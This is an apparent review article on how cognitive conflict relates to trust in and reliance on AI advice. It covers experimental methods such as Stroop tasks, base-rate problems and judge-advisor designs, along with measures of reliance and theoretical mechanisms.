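# Cognitive conflict and reliance on AI advice

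## What do cognitive conflict, trust and reliance mean?

People often ask an AI system for advice on a question they cannot settle alone. Psychologists have mostly studied the two parts of this situation separately. Those who study cognitive conflict look at what happens when a person has incompatible answers in mind at once, while those who study advice taking look at how far people let someone else's answer change their own.

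Suppose an emergency doctor sees a thin dark line across the bone in a wrist X-ray. It could be a fracture or the harmless channel of a blood vessel. Both readings look right to her, and they call for different treatment. She then opens the hospital's AI tool, which marks the X-ray as a fracture. Being torn might make her more likely to accept the tool's answer, because it breaks the tie, or less likely, because she grows wary and looks again for herself. The effect of the conflict itself is hard to isolate because it usually occurs when the X-ray is difficult, she is unsure, and the ward is busy, and the tool may also contradict her.

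### Cognitive conflict and its neighbours

Cognitive conflict occurs when two or more incompatible responses or judgements are active at once. The standard laboratory example is the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word such as "green" printed in red ink and have to name the ink colour. Practised readers cannot help reading the word, so "green" competes with "red", and they answer more slowly and make more mistakes than when the word and ink match. *The Role of Subjective Experiences in Conflict Tasks* (Questienne, van Dijck and Gevers, 2021) gives an everyday example. A driver is waiting at a red light while a policeman holds up his hand to stop her. When the light turns green, her right leg muscles tighten, although the policeman's hand is still up.

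People do not always notice the source of a conflict. In some of the experiments that Questienne and colleagues review, an arrow flashed too briefly for participants to see, and then a visible arrow pointed the same or the opposite way. Participants could still tell matching from mismatching trials better than chance, and they found the mismatching ones harder. Researchers still disagree about whether people must be aware of a conflict before it changes what they do next. Abrahamse and Braem (2015), in *Experience a conflict*, discuss a claim by Kobe Desender's group that the conscious experience of conflict matters, and that competition between responses is not enough.

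Several other states tend to turn up together with conflict. Each can also occur alone.

| State | That state without conflict | Conflict without that state |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty: not knowing which answer is right or what will happen | The doctor does not know what the next patient's film will show, and no two answers compete | The driver knows that the policeman's signal counts, yet her leg tightens at the green light |
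| Low confidence: giving one's own answer a small chance of being right | A student has a single idea about the film and gives it a 30% chance | Someone names the ink of a mismatched Stroop word and is almost certain of the answer |
| Task difficulty: how long a task takes people and how often they fail | Counting 200 faint specks on a film | Naming the ink of a mismatched word, which nearly everyone manages |
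| Mental load: how much a person has to keep in mind | Reading a clear film while remembering five patients' names | One film, nothing to remember, two readings |
| Cognitive dissonance: discomfort at noticing that one's beliefs or actions do not fit together | A doctor who calls AI tools worthless realises that she opens one every day | Two readings compete, and neither touches anything she has said or done |
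| Disagreement with an advisor | The doctor is sure of a fracture, the tool marks the film as normal, and she dismisses it | She is torn before she has seen any advice |

Of these, low confidence is the easiest to mistake for conflict, because people who feel torn are usually also unsure. Guzda, Siedlecka and Gruszka (2026), in *Cognitive Control and Metacognition*, separated the two. In their first experiment, 66 people did a Stroop task, and on half the trials they also had to report the position of a dashed line, which added to their mental load. After each trial they rated their answer from 1 ("certainly wrong") to 13 ("certainly correct"). Conflict cut accuracy from 97% to 94%, and so did the extra task. Yet on the trials that people got right, conflict lowered average confidence only from 12.56 to 12.50, a drop that is statistically reliable but practically negligible. The Stroop task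 is a special case, though, because the instructions tell people which of the two responses is right. The doctor has no such instructions, so her conflict and her doubt probably go together much more closely.

Felt difficulty is no more reliable as a measure of conflict, because it also depends on other cues. In *Subjective experience of difficulty depends on multiple cues*, Desender, Van Opstal and Van den Bussche (2017) found that people more often called a trial easy when the stimulus contained no conflict, when they had answered fast, or when they had given the same response on the previous trial.

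Conflict in the evidence is a separate kind of conflict. Pushkarskaya, Smithson and colleagues (2015), in *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict*, describe a visitor to a horse race with two knowledgeable friends. In one version the friends confidently back different horses; in the other they agree that the odds are unclear. The researchers built card lotteries around the same two situations and analysed the choices of 32 people, who could take a sure $3 or bet on winning $10. People avoided bets with contradictory information more than bets with vague information, and how much a person disliked one did not predict how much they disliked the other. Smithson's *Conflict aversion* (1999) offers a reason: when two sources disagree, the listener has to disagree with at least one of them, and may start to doubt both. Pushkarskaya and colleagues distinguish conflict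 between experts, which more effort does not resolve, from cognitive conflict of the Stroop kind, where more effort leads to the right answer. The doctor could face either kind, depending on whether the film contains the answer.

"Cognitive conflict" can also mean disagreement between people who judge the same case. Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, describe the research tradition that uses the phrase this way, which began with Kenneth Hammond's theory of 1965. The phrase also appears in the title of a founding paper on advice taking, Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). A paper with "cognitive conflict" in its title may therefore be about disagreement between people rather than conflict within one person's mind.

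### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that one can depend on an advisor, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales. Reliance is behaviour. A person relies on advice when she acts on it, and researchers measure this by what she chooses or how far she moves her answer towards the advice. Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic model in which people first judge a system trustworthy, then trust it, then act on it. But people's behaviour often doesn't match their trust. A doctor may follow a tool she distrusts because forty patients are waiting, or never use a tool she thinks highly of.

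*Dissociated Responses to AI* (Aydin and Malle, 2024) reports such a break in two surveys. The surveys used two legal dilemmas, whether to grant a prisoner parole and whether to accept an insanity plea. A test group's average ratings on both had been close to the middle of the scale. Participants marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100, read an argument for one side, and marked their view again. Some were told the argument came from a "legal advisor" and others that it came from an "AI legal advisor".

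In the first survey, with 196 people, arguments for parole raised support by 5.1 points and arguments against it lowered support by 8.9. For the insanity plea, the shifts were 8.8 points up and 7.3 down. Labelling the advisor as an AI made no reliable difference to these shifts. But on the insanity plea, people approved of the AI advisor less, rating it 49.1 out of 100 and the human advisor 59.0. On parole, the ratings were 54.1 and 62.0, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance.

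In the second survey, each of 211 people received arguments from both advisors on opposite sides of one case. The two advisors were again equally persuasive. This time participants also rated their trust in each advisor from 0 to 5. They rated the AI slightly lower on competence and reliability (3.14 against 3.47) and much lower on integrity and sincerity (2.54 against 3.48). Trust in an advisor was essentially unrelated to how far its argument moved people, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.03.

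The respondents were onlookers with nothing at stake, reading well-made arguments about two cases. Aydin and Malle infer from average support near the midpoint of the scale that the cases produced "decision conflict". But an average near 50 can come from people who are torn or from two opposing groups that are each quite sure. Ratings in the first survey varied widely, with standard deviations of 28 and 30 points, so the sample probably included both. The surveys are good evidence that trust and persuasion don't always go together, but they are poor evidence about people who feel torn.

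A cross-cultural preprint cited by Everett and colleagues found the same separation. People reported less trust in AI moral advisors than in human ones but updated their judgements to a similar degree. People can also trust AI more without clearly acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity after a live chat with ChatGPT, with another participant, or with nobody. People rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human advisors, by 0.92 standard deviations. Yet average donations were £25.8 after the chatbot, £28.3 after a human and £30.4 after no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance. This may be partly because both kinds of advisor suggested about £36 when they named a sum, so people who trusted the chatbot more had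 no different advice to follow.

Trust and reliance are still related. In the fact-checking experiment of *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more also followed it more, but the correlation was 0.425, so over 80% of the variation in following had other causes. Researchers also sometimes use "trust" to mean reliance. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, write that participants "trusted" chatbots more than human advisors (83% against 65%), but those percentages measure how often an advisor persuaded the participant, which is reliance.

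### How experiments measure reliance

Most experiments on advice follow one procedure, the judge-advisor system. It has three steps.

1. The participant, or "judge", answers a question alone and often states how confident she is.
2. She sees the advisor's answer, sometimes with a label that names a person or an algorithm as its source.
3. She gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. Any bonus for accuracy usually depends on this one.

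Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used this procedure with 202 people, who guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds (the true figure was 164), and guessed again. The procedure depends on the first guess. If the doctor reports a fracture only after the tool has marked one, and gave no judgement beforehand, nobody can tell whether she followed the tool or would have reported the fracture anyway.

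For numerical answers the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the judge first says 100, the advice is 140, and she ends on 130. She has covered 30 of the 40 units between her first answer and the advice, so the weight is 30/40 = 0.75. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it scores 1. When the advisor is another person picked at random, a judge does best on average by moving halfway to the advice, a weight of 0.5. Logg and colleagues note that people typically move only 30–35% of the way.

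The weight is undefined when the advice equals the judge's first answer, because the denominator is zero. Researchers cannot score such trials, although the advice may well have had an effect, such as making a hesitant judge more confident. When the advice is very close to the first answer, a small change can produce an extreme weight. A judge who says 139, sees 140 and ends on 143 gets a weight of 4. Logg and colleagues followed common practice and set all values above 1 to 1 and all values below 0 to 0. A value below 0 means that the judge moved away from the advice, but the trimming makes her look like someone who ignored it. If conflict sometimes drives people away from a machine, the trimmed data will not show it. Averages can also hide differences between people. A mean weight of 0.5 fits a group in which everybody goes halfway, but also one in which half adopt the advice and half ignore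 it.

Yes-or-no answers have no distance between them to measure, so researchers use the switch rate, which is the share of disagreements in which a person abandons her first choice for the advised one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this the "switch fraction". Suppose the doctor reads 100 films, the tool differs from her on 20, and she changes her answer on 8 of those. Her switch rate is 40%. Her final answers match the tool's on 88 films, but 80 of those matched already, so the agreement rate would greatly overstate her reliance. If the tool was wrong on 5 of the 20 and she switched on 3 of those 5, her rate of over-reliance is 60%.

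Switch rates can mislead when comparing torn people with settled ones. For example, an AI tool might mark an X-ray as normal and lower two doctors' estimates of the chance of a fracture by 20 percentage points each. One drops from 55% to 35% and changes her answer, while the other drops from 90% to 70% and keeps hers. The tool influenced both equally, but the switch rate counts only the first. Torn people may switch more often merely because they started closer to the point at which they would change their answer.

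### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

An older debate concerns the source of the advice rather than the judge's state of mind. Algorithm aversion means using a machine's advice less than equally good or worse human advice. In the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, then chose whether a statistical model or a human forecaster would determine their bonus. The model forecast better in every study, but people who had seen it perform, and therefore err, chose it less often than people who had not. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to use advice more when it is said to come from a machine. In Logg and colleagues' weight-guessing experiment, people gave the same number an average weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed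 to other people. Logg and colleagues also object that later writers cite Dietvorst and colleagues as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, although participants who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. The two results are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion in an all-or-nothing choice after people had seen the model err, while Logg and colleagues found appreciation in partial adjustments to advice with no track record shown.

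Recent studies disagree about whether people prefer advice from AI or from humans. Schultze and Darrah (2025), in *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, report that judge-advisor studies rarely show aversion, and that their own preregistered experiment, designed to elicit it, showed appreciation instead. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies in which people favoured AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and favoured humans otherwise. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis, which found a strong "human superiority effect". Jones and colleagues found that chatbots beat human advisors, but each advisor made its own case in conversation, so the chatbots may have won because they argued better, not because people favour machines.

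## How do experimenters induce conflict and check that it was felt?

To test whether conflict changes how people use advice, an experimenter has to make some people feel torn and leave others settled while keeping everything else the same. Keeping everything else the same is the hardest part, because every common way of inducing conflict also changes something else.

### Response-conflict tasks

With the Stroop task, experimenters come closest to switching conflict on and off. In *The Stroop Task Influences Product Evaluations* (2021), 66 people did 40 Stroop trials, clicking a button to report the ink colour. The word named the same colour as the ink on half of the trials and a different colour on the other half. People took 1,345 milliseconds on average when the colours matched and 1,568 when they differed. Mistakes were rare in both cases, at 0.05 per person on matching trials and 0.38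 on the others.

In the flanker task, people respond to the middle letter of a row and ignore its neighbours. Questienne and colleagues describe a version with four letters, in which people press a left key for S or M and a right key for P or H. In the row SSMSS, the letters differ but are all assigned to the left key. In SSPSS, the middle letter is assigned to the right key and its neighbours to the left. People reported a stronger urge to make a mistake with SSPSS than with SSMSS, so competition between the two key presses seems to increase that urge beyond any effect of seeing mismatched letters.

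This kind of conflict is brief. Janczyk, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks*, review a model that treats a decision as a running total of evidence. In simplified form:

evidence at time t = μt + P(t) + noise

The term μt is the evidence from the feature people should use, such as the ink colour, and it grows steadily. P(t) is the influence of the feature they should ignore, such as the word, and it rises, peaks and fades to zero. It is positive when the word matches the colour and negative when the two clash. The person answers correctly if the total reaches an upper limit first, and incorrectly if it reaches a lower limit first. Because the word's influence comes early, people make the most errors in their fastest responses to mismatched words.

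The conflict in a Stroop trial is probably over by the time someone has answered. If AI advice appears only afterwards, the experiment tests the after-effects of conflict, such as sharper attention or a worse mood.

The change of mood is a confound because a run of mismatched trials may leave people tired or irritated, which could affect their trust in a machine whether or not conflict does. Damen, Strick and colleagues showed people colour words for two seconds each, followed by one of two abstract shapes. People later rated their liking for the shape that had followed mismatched words at 4.5 out of 9, and for the other shape at 6.0. The difference disappeared when the words stayed up for only a fifth of a second. People also tend to avoid conflict. In *Switching Between Cognitive Control States?* (Ileri-Tayar, Bugg and Kool, 2026), people chose repeatedly between decks of cards that led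 to Stroop trials, and they tended to avoid the deck with more interference although nobody had told them how the decks differed.

### Problems with a tempting wrong answer

The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of three short puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind immediately. In the best known, people have to work out the price of a ball. They know that it costs $1.10 together with a bat, and that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the price of the bat $1.05.

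Experimenters usually remove the conflict by deleting the words "more than the ball", so that the bat costs $1.00 and 10 cents is the correct answer. This also removes nearly all the errors, so the two versions differ in difficulty as well as in conflict. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Mata, 2023) used a different control, in which a cake and a piece of fruit cost $8.47 together and the cake costs $6.71. People don't think of an answer immediately and have to calculate the price of the fruit ($1.76). The arithmetic is arguably harder, yet about 100 people solved an average of 2.44 out of 3 such problems, compared with only 1.36 out of 3 problems that had a tempting wrong answer.

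The larger difficulty is that people who fall for the tempting answer often don't seem torn. In the same study, they rated their confidence in their wrong answers at 6.27 on a scale from 1 to 9. In two of Mata's other studies, students were as confident in their wrong answers on the test as in their right answers to general-knowledge questions. Someone who writes "10 cents" and moves on may have had only one answer in mind, and so felt no conflict even though the puzzle was designed to create it.

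Another practical drawback is that the test is so widely published that many participants may already know the answers. *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively* avoids this risk by using a newer version. Scores also rise with general cognitive ability, according to research that *Italian adaptation and validation of the International Cognitive Ability Resource* cites. If people who solve the puzzles use AI advice differently from people who don't, ability may be the reason.

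Base-rate problems create conflict by pairing a description of a person with group proportions that suggest a different answer. In an example from *Biased but in Doubt* (De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman, 2011), a psychologist has descriptions of 995 women and 5 men and draws one at random. The description is of Jo, a 23-year-old engineering student who spends Friday nights driving around with friends, listening to loud music and drinking beer. Participants judge whether Jo is more likely to be a man or a woman. The description fits a stereotype of men, but almost everyone in the group is a woman.

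Suppose the description fits men ten times as often as it fits women. The 5 men count for 50 and the 995 women for 995, so the chance that Jo is a man is 50/1,045, or about 5%. To remove the conflict, the experimenter swaps the numbers, so the group has 995 men and 5 women. The description stays the same word for word, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the two versions of the bat-and-ball puzzle. *Increasing conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation* presents a graded version, in which the description itself can suggest two answers.

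When the groups are closer in size, the answer that the stereotype suggests may be correct. In *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2023) used groups such as 700 nurses and 300 writers, and told participants that a person drawn from the group was creative. If creative people are three times as common among writers as among nurses, creative writers outnumber creative nurses by 9 to 7, and "writer" is the better guess. Yang and colleagues sensibly call the two answers "stereotypical" and "base-rate" instead of wrong and right. In a study of AI advice, an experimenter who scored "writer" as an error would record reasonable reliance on the advice as over-reliance.

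### Hard images and moral cases

Experimenters can also make people unsure with a picture that is hard to classify. In a simple version, a person sees an altered photograph for a second, says whether it shows a cat or a dog, and rates her confidence. The experimenter can add visual noise, which weakens the evidence for both answers and may leave the person with no idea what she saw. Another option is to blend a cat with a dog, which supplies evidence for both answers and should make them compete. Both kinds of picture produce slow, hesitant and often wrong answers, so experimenters cannot tell from those results alone whether people felt torn or just could not make out the picture.

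Making an image harder to see can slow people down without adding to their conflict. Janczyk and colleagues describe an experiment that varied the strength of the target's colour in two conflict tasks, the flanker task and the Simon task. In the Simon task, people press a left or right key according to what a stimulus is and ignore which side of the screen it is on. The strength of the colour changed response times by about 50 milliseconds overall, but conflict slowed responses by much the same amount whether the colour was strong or weak.

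In moral cases, both answers can have good reasons behind them. A typical trial is a trolley problem, in which the person decides whether to sacrifice one life to save five. An experimenter can weaken the conflict by making the sacrifice save nobody, but this also changes the stakes and probably the emotional weight of the case. Because people dispute which answer is right, researchers can measure whether advice changes someone's choice but not whether that person over-relied on it. People can also disagree about a dilemma without any of them feeling torn, as with the parole and insanity cases in Aydin and Malle's surveys. Researchers therefore need to check separately that participants felt conflict, and the check may not show it. In the moral dilemmas used in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), reported workload did not differ reliably between groups.

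### Advice that contradicts the participant

An experimenter can also script the AI to disagree. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read short descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. A recorded AI voice then agreed with the person's choice in four of the eight cases and argued for another diagnosis in the other four. Because the script depended only on the person's choice, the AI could contradict anyone on any case, however easy.

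People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. That gap doesn't measure how conflict affects reliance, because when the AI agreed, it offered no alternative to switch to. A contradiction also brings new information. The AI gave two or three sentences of reasons, and a person might find them convincing and switch without feeling torn. Someone sure of her own answer might also feel no conflict and conclude that the tool is poor.

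Disagreement can also be a clue to the machine's accuracy, unless the experimenter prevents this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people made judgements about used cars with advice from an AI that drew on several kinds of data. The parts of the advice sometimes agreed and sometimes didn't, but the AI was right 75% of the time in both cases. The researchers did not record whether participants looked at the separate parts on each trial, so some may never have noticed the disagreement.

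Repeated contradiction might also annoy people. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested this with 55 expert users and found that those who had experienced more disagreement were not reliably less willing to accept the AI's advice later. With so few people, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Why time pressure and memory load are different

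Deadlines and memory tasks make it harder to think, but they don't give people a competing answer. Researchers sometimes treat them as if they made people feel torn.

Reasoning researchers use time pressure and memory load for another purpose, to test whether people notice a conflict when they can't think carefully. Yang and colleagues cite several experiments in which people still showed signs of noticing it when the pressure or load was severe. These experiments make sense only if load and conflict are different things.

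Deadlines can also change reliance by themselves. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had 25 seconds disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people who had 10. An experimenter who treated the 10-second limit as a conflict manipulation would conclude that conflict causes over-reliance, but the participants may have lacked time to spot the error. Time pressure does not always increase over-reliance. In a pathology study that the same paper cites, AI advice that matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate tended to reinforce it, but less so under time pressure.

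A better design crosses the two factors, as Guzda and colleagues did when they added a second task to half of their Stroop trials. In a study of advice, one group would get problems with conflict and another would get problems without it, and half of each group would work under a deadline. If the deadline raises reliance equally in both groups, conflict does not explain the increase.

### Checking that people felt conflict

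A manipulation check measures whether an experiment produced the intended state. The most common one for conflict is response time. In the study by Yang and colleagues, students who gave the stereotypical answer took 5.0 seconds when the group sizes favored the other answer and 3.6 seconds when the group sizes and description agreed. The researchers showed the groups and their sizes first and started the clock when the description appeared, so as to time thinking rather than reading.

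People may answer slowly because of conflict, but also because the material is long or hard or because they are being careful. Comparing problems whose clues conflict with problems whose clues agree can also mislead, because agreement may make answers unusually fast. *EXPLICITLY AWARE OF CONFLICT* (2017), a master's thesis, raises this objection and adds neutral problems. In Yang and colleagues' neutral problems, the description says only that a sailor or journalist has dark hair, so only the numbers in each group suggest an answer. Suppose people took 5.0 seconds when the clues conflicted, 4.7 on neutral problems and 3.6 when the clues agreed. Agreement would then account for 1.1 seconds of the 1.4-second gap between conflict and agreement.

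Experimenters also commonly check for lower confidence. Yang and colleagues' students were 78% confident in stereotypical answers that went against the numbers and 87% confident when the stereotype and the numbers agreed. De Neys and colleagues chose confidence because a brain signal or a slow response might show only that some part of the brain had registered the conflict. If people also become less sure, the conflict has affected how they judge their answer. But conflict can raise confidence. In three of Mata's four studies, people who solved a problem with a trap were more confident than people who correctly answered a question without one, perhaps because they had seen the trap and avoided it. Mata suspects that conflict lowers confidence mainly where nobody can verify the answer, as in moral dilemmas.

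Only self-reports are direct evidence of what people felt. Experimenters ask how hard a trial was, how strong the urge to make a mistake was, or how divided the person felt between answers. In *Does conflict help or hurt cognitive control?*, people rated the difficulty of Stroop and flanker trials at 4.2 on average with conflict and 2.6 without it. But people can see that a word and its colour clash, and may rate that instead of what they feel. Questienne's group therefore recorded muscle activity in both hands. In tasks of this kind, the muscles of the wrong hand twitch just before the right answer on 15–20% of trials. These twitches helped predict how strong an urge to make a mistake people reported, which suggests that the ratings reflect competition between responses.

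The conflict people feel may still not match their behaviour. Questienne and colleagues describe a patient who reported no difficulty with mismatched Stroop words, although she knew that she answered them more slowly. They also describe an experiment in which researchers told people that a hidden arrow might conflict with the visible one. Many trials had no hidden arrow, but people sometimes reported a conflict on these trials and then responded as people do after a real one.

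Reasoning researchers also disagree about whether people are consciously aware of conflict. When people think aloud about base-rate problems, those who follow the description hardly ever mention the numbers, so De Neys and colleagues regard the conflict as a gut feeling that people cannot put into words. Participants in the master's thesis were asked about the conflict afterwards and reported more conscious awareness of it than this view allows. But the question itself may have made them notice the conflict, so neither method settles the dispute.

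Experimenters can look for conflict during a decision by tracking mouse movements. The person moves the cursor from the bottom of the screen to one of two answers at the top, and a path that bends towards the rejected answer suggests that it competed with the chosen one for a while. The path can also bend because the person began to move before deciding. Brain recordings are ambiguous too. The anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, becomes more active during conflict, but researchers dispute whether it responds to conflict itself, to time spent on the task or to the likelihood of error. Mouse paths and brain recordings can support the claim that two answers competed, but they cannot show that the person felt torn.

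Evidence that people noticed conflict on one task does not show that they will notice it on another. *Conflict detection across various probabilistic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that fewer people showed signs of noticing conflict as problems became more complex, and that people who showed signs on one task often did not on the next. A study of AI advice should therefore check for conflict in its own task. It should do this before the advice appears, because the advice may create or resolve a conflict.

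### Conflict adaptation

People handle conflict better just after they have experienced it, an effect psychologists call conflict adaptation. In a Stroop task, a mismatched word might slow someone by 200 milliseconds after a matching word, but by only 120 milliseconds after another mismatched word.

The standard explanation is that the brain monitors how strongly the possible responses compete. *Strategic attention to memory* describes a model in which the amount of conflict is the product of the responses' activations. If "red" has an activation of 0.9 and "green" 0.1, the conflict is 0.09, but if the activations are 0.6 and 0.5, it is 0.30. More conflict on one trial increases attention to the ink colour on the next, which reduces interference from the word.

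Frequent conflict can undo a manipulation because people adapt to it. Suppose an experimenter shows one group 80% mismatched words and another group 20%, then gives both groups advice from an AI. The first group meets more conflicts, but each one disrupts them less, and they may be more attentive by the time they see the advice. If they catch more of the AI's errors, the cause could be better focus rather than a feeling of conflict.

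Schmidt, Notebaert and Van Den Bussche (2015), in *Is conflict adaptation an illusion?*, argue that people who seem to adapt to conflict may instead be learning regularities in the task. In a Stroop task with four colours, where word and ink match on half the trials, the word "blue" appears in blue half the time and in each other colour a sixth of the time, so the word helps people predict the ink. Duthoo, Abrahamse and colleagues (2014), in *The Congruency Sequence Effect 3.0*, removed such regularities from two Stroop tasks and a flanker task, and adaptation could still appear in all three. Learning may add to the effect, but it probably does not explain all of it.

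People who have met a few trick questions in a reasoning experiment may start to look for the trick. Yang and colleagues used 18 main problems, compared with 132 in an earlier study, and suggest giving each person just one. That removes the practice effect but requires many more participants. Experimenters who must use repeated trials can at least compare the first few with the rest to see whether the conflict has worn off.

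### The methods compared

| Method | Source of the conflict | Main confound | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop or flanker task | A feature to be ignored triggers a rival response | Worse mood and sharper attention afterwards | Slower responses, more errors |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | A quick wrong answer against a worked-out one | Difficulty, ability, familiarity with the puzzles | Lower confidence, feeling divided |
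| Base-rate problem | A description against group sizes | Agreeing clues speed up the control version | Slower responses, lower confidence |
| Hard or ambiguous image | Evidence for two readings, if the image supplies it | Difficulty and plain uncertainty | Lower confidence, more errors |
| Moral case | Good reasons on both sides | Emotion, stakes, no agreed right answer | Self-reported conflict or effort |
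| Contradicting advice | The machine's answer against the person's own | New information, doubts about the machine | Slower final decisions, change in confidence |

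## Why might conflict push people toward a machine's advice or away from it?

If an experiment makes people feel torn, they might follow a machine's advice more, less or just as much. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms that could affect reliance in different ways. Most come from research on other subjects, including factory control rooms and word puzzles, so their implications for AI advice are largely predictions.

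### A statistical benchmark

Suppose a doctor and an AI tool each estimate how many days a patient will need off work. Both are unbiased, meaning their estimates are right on average. Their errors are independent, so the tool's estimate is no more likely to be too high when the doctor's is.

Her final estimate is a weighted average, with a weight of w on the tool's number and 1 − w on her own. The standard deviation is roughly the size of a typical error, and the variance is its square. For the average:

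combined variance = w² × machine's error variance + (1 − w)² × own error variance

The combined variance is smallest when

weight on the machine = own error variance / (own error variance + machine's error variance)

This is also her best weight of advice. If she first says 40 days and the tool says 60, the formula gives these results:

| What she believes | Own standard deviation | Machine's standard deviation | Weight on the machine | Final answer |
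|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are equally accurate | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 50 days |
| Conflict has made her doubt herself | 20 | 10 | 0.8 | 56 days |
| Disagreement has made her doubt the tool | 10 | 20 | 0.2 | 44 days |
| She doubts both | 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 50 days |

If she doubts her own estimate and doubles its standard deviation, its variance rises from 100 to 400 and the weight on the tool's advice rises to 400/500. If she doubts the tool and doubles its standard deviation instead, that weight falls to 100/500. Whether conflict should increase or reduce her reliance therefore depends on whether she doubts herself or the tool.

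A person who has two competing readings of a film before getting any advice has a reason to doubt herself. A contradiction from the tool is harder to interpret. If her errors and the tool's each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 days, their estimates should differ by more than 28 days only about one time in twenty. If they differ by 50 days, at least one is probably less accurate than she thought, but she can't tell which from the gap alone.

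The formula gives the best answer only if her beliefs about accuracy are right. Suppose conflict makes her feel less accurate, but her true standard deviation is still 10. She would then give the tool a weight of 0.8 when 0.5 is best, and her typical error would be 8.2 days instead of 7.1. The formula also assumes that her errors and the tool's are independent. If the same misleading details often affect both, giving their errors a correlation of 0.5, the best weights in the two unequal cases become 1 for the more accurate estimate and 0 for the other.

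### Trust against self-confidence

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray developed a rule to predict when operators will run a process by hand and when they will leave it to automatic controllers. Operators use the automation when they trust it more than their own ability, and otherwise work by hand. If conflict lowers a person's self-confidence but doesn't change her trust in the automation, the rule predicts that she will rely on it more.

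This rule is all-or-nothing, unlike the statistical formula. Suppose someone rates her trust in a tool at 6 out of 10. If conflict lowers her self-confidence from 9 to 7, she still works alone, but if conflict lowers it from 7 to 5, she hands the task to the tool.

In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. A statistical model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the controllers, based on their trust and self-confidence over time and each person's general leaning for or against automation. The fit is strong, but the personal leanings contributed to it, and using a controller may also have changed how much people trusted it.

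Another result from a simulated pasteurisation plant, reported in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992), fits the rule less well. When disturbances made the plant harder to control by hand, very few operators switched to automatic control, even when staying manual led to a catastrophic failure. When faults disabled the automatic control instead, operators did switch to manual control. Both kinds of control took the same number of keystrokes, so the effort of switching does not explain the difference. The operators may have stayed confident while they were failing. That would fit the rule, but it would also mean that difficulty does not reliably lower self-confidence. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) also fits the rule less well, because it found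 that trust predicted reliance while self-confidence did not.

These studies all varied the task's difficulty or the machine's quality, but none varied conflict. The rule is also unhelpful for someone who trusts neither herself nor the tool. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe a driving study in which people with low self-confidence and low trust in automated hazard signs were in a "double bind", which added to their workload.

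### Conflict as an unpleasant signal

Conflict may also affect reliance without changing anyone's estimate of accuracy. On this account, being torn between two answers feels slightly unpleasant, and the feeling carries over to whatever comes next. If that is an AI tool, people should like it less, perhaps trust it less, and so follow its advice less.

Experiments with Stroop words support the first steps. *The role of affect and reward in the conflict-triggered adjustment* summarises work in which people classified negative words faster after a mismatched colour word and positive words faster after a matching one. In *Conflict-Elicited Negative Evaluations of Neutral Stimuli*, Goller, Kroiss and Ansorge (2019) showed 48 people with no experience of Chinese characters a colour word for 0.4 seconds, followed immediately by a Chinese character. They judged the character negative on 54.5% of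 trials after a mismatched word and 38.1% after a matching one. *The Stroop Task Influences Product Evaluations* extends the idea to consumer products.

The feeling does not always carry over. When Goller and colleagues made mismatched words more frequent, the gap narrowed to 49.1% versus 44.8% and was no longer reliable. Timing also matters. In *The time course of the aversive conflict signal* (2015), people judged neutral words more negatively when they appeared 0.2 or 0.4 seconds after a conflicting Stroop word appeared. At 0.8 seconds, which is still less time than a person needs to read a recommendation, the effect was absent or even reversed.

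Repeatedly pairing something with conflict may leave a more durable impression. In *When conflict influences liking*, Damen, Strick and colleagues (2018) found a difference in liking for abstract shapes at the end of the experiment, after repeated pairings. A doctor who opens an AI tool only when she is torn could similarly come to associate it with those moments. But the difference in liking came partly from people enjoying the matching words. Without a neutral comparison, an experimenter could mistake this effect for dislike caused by conflict.

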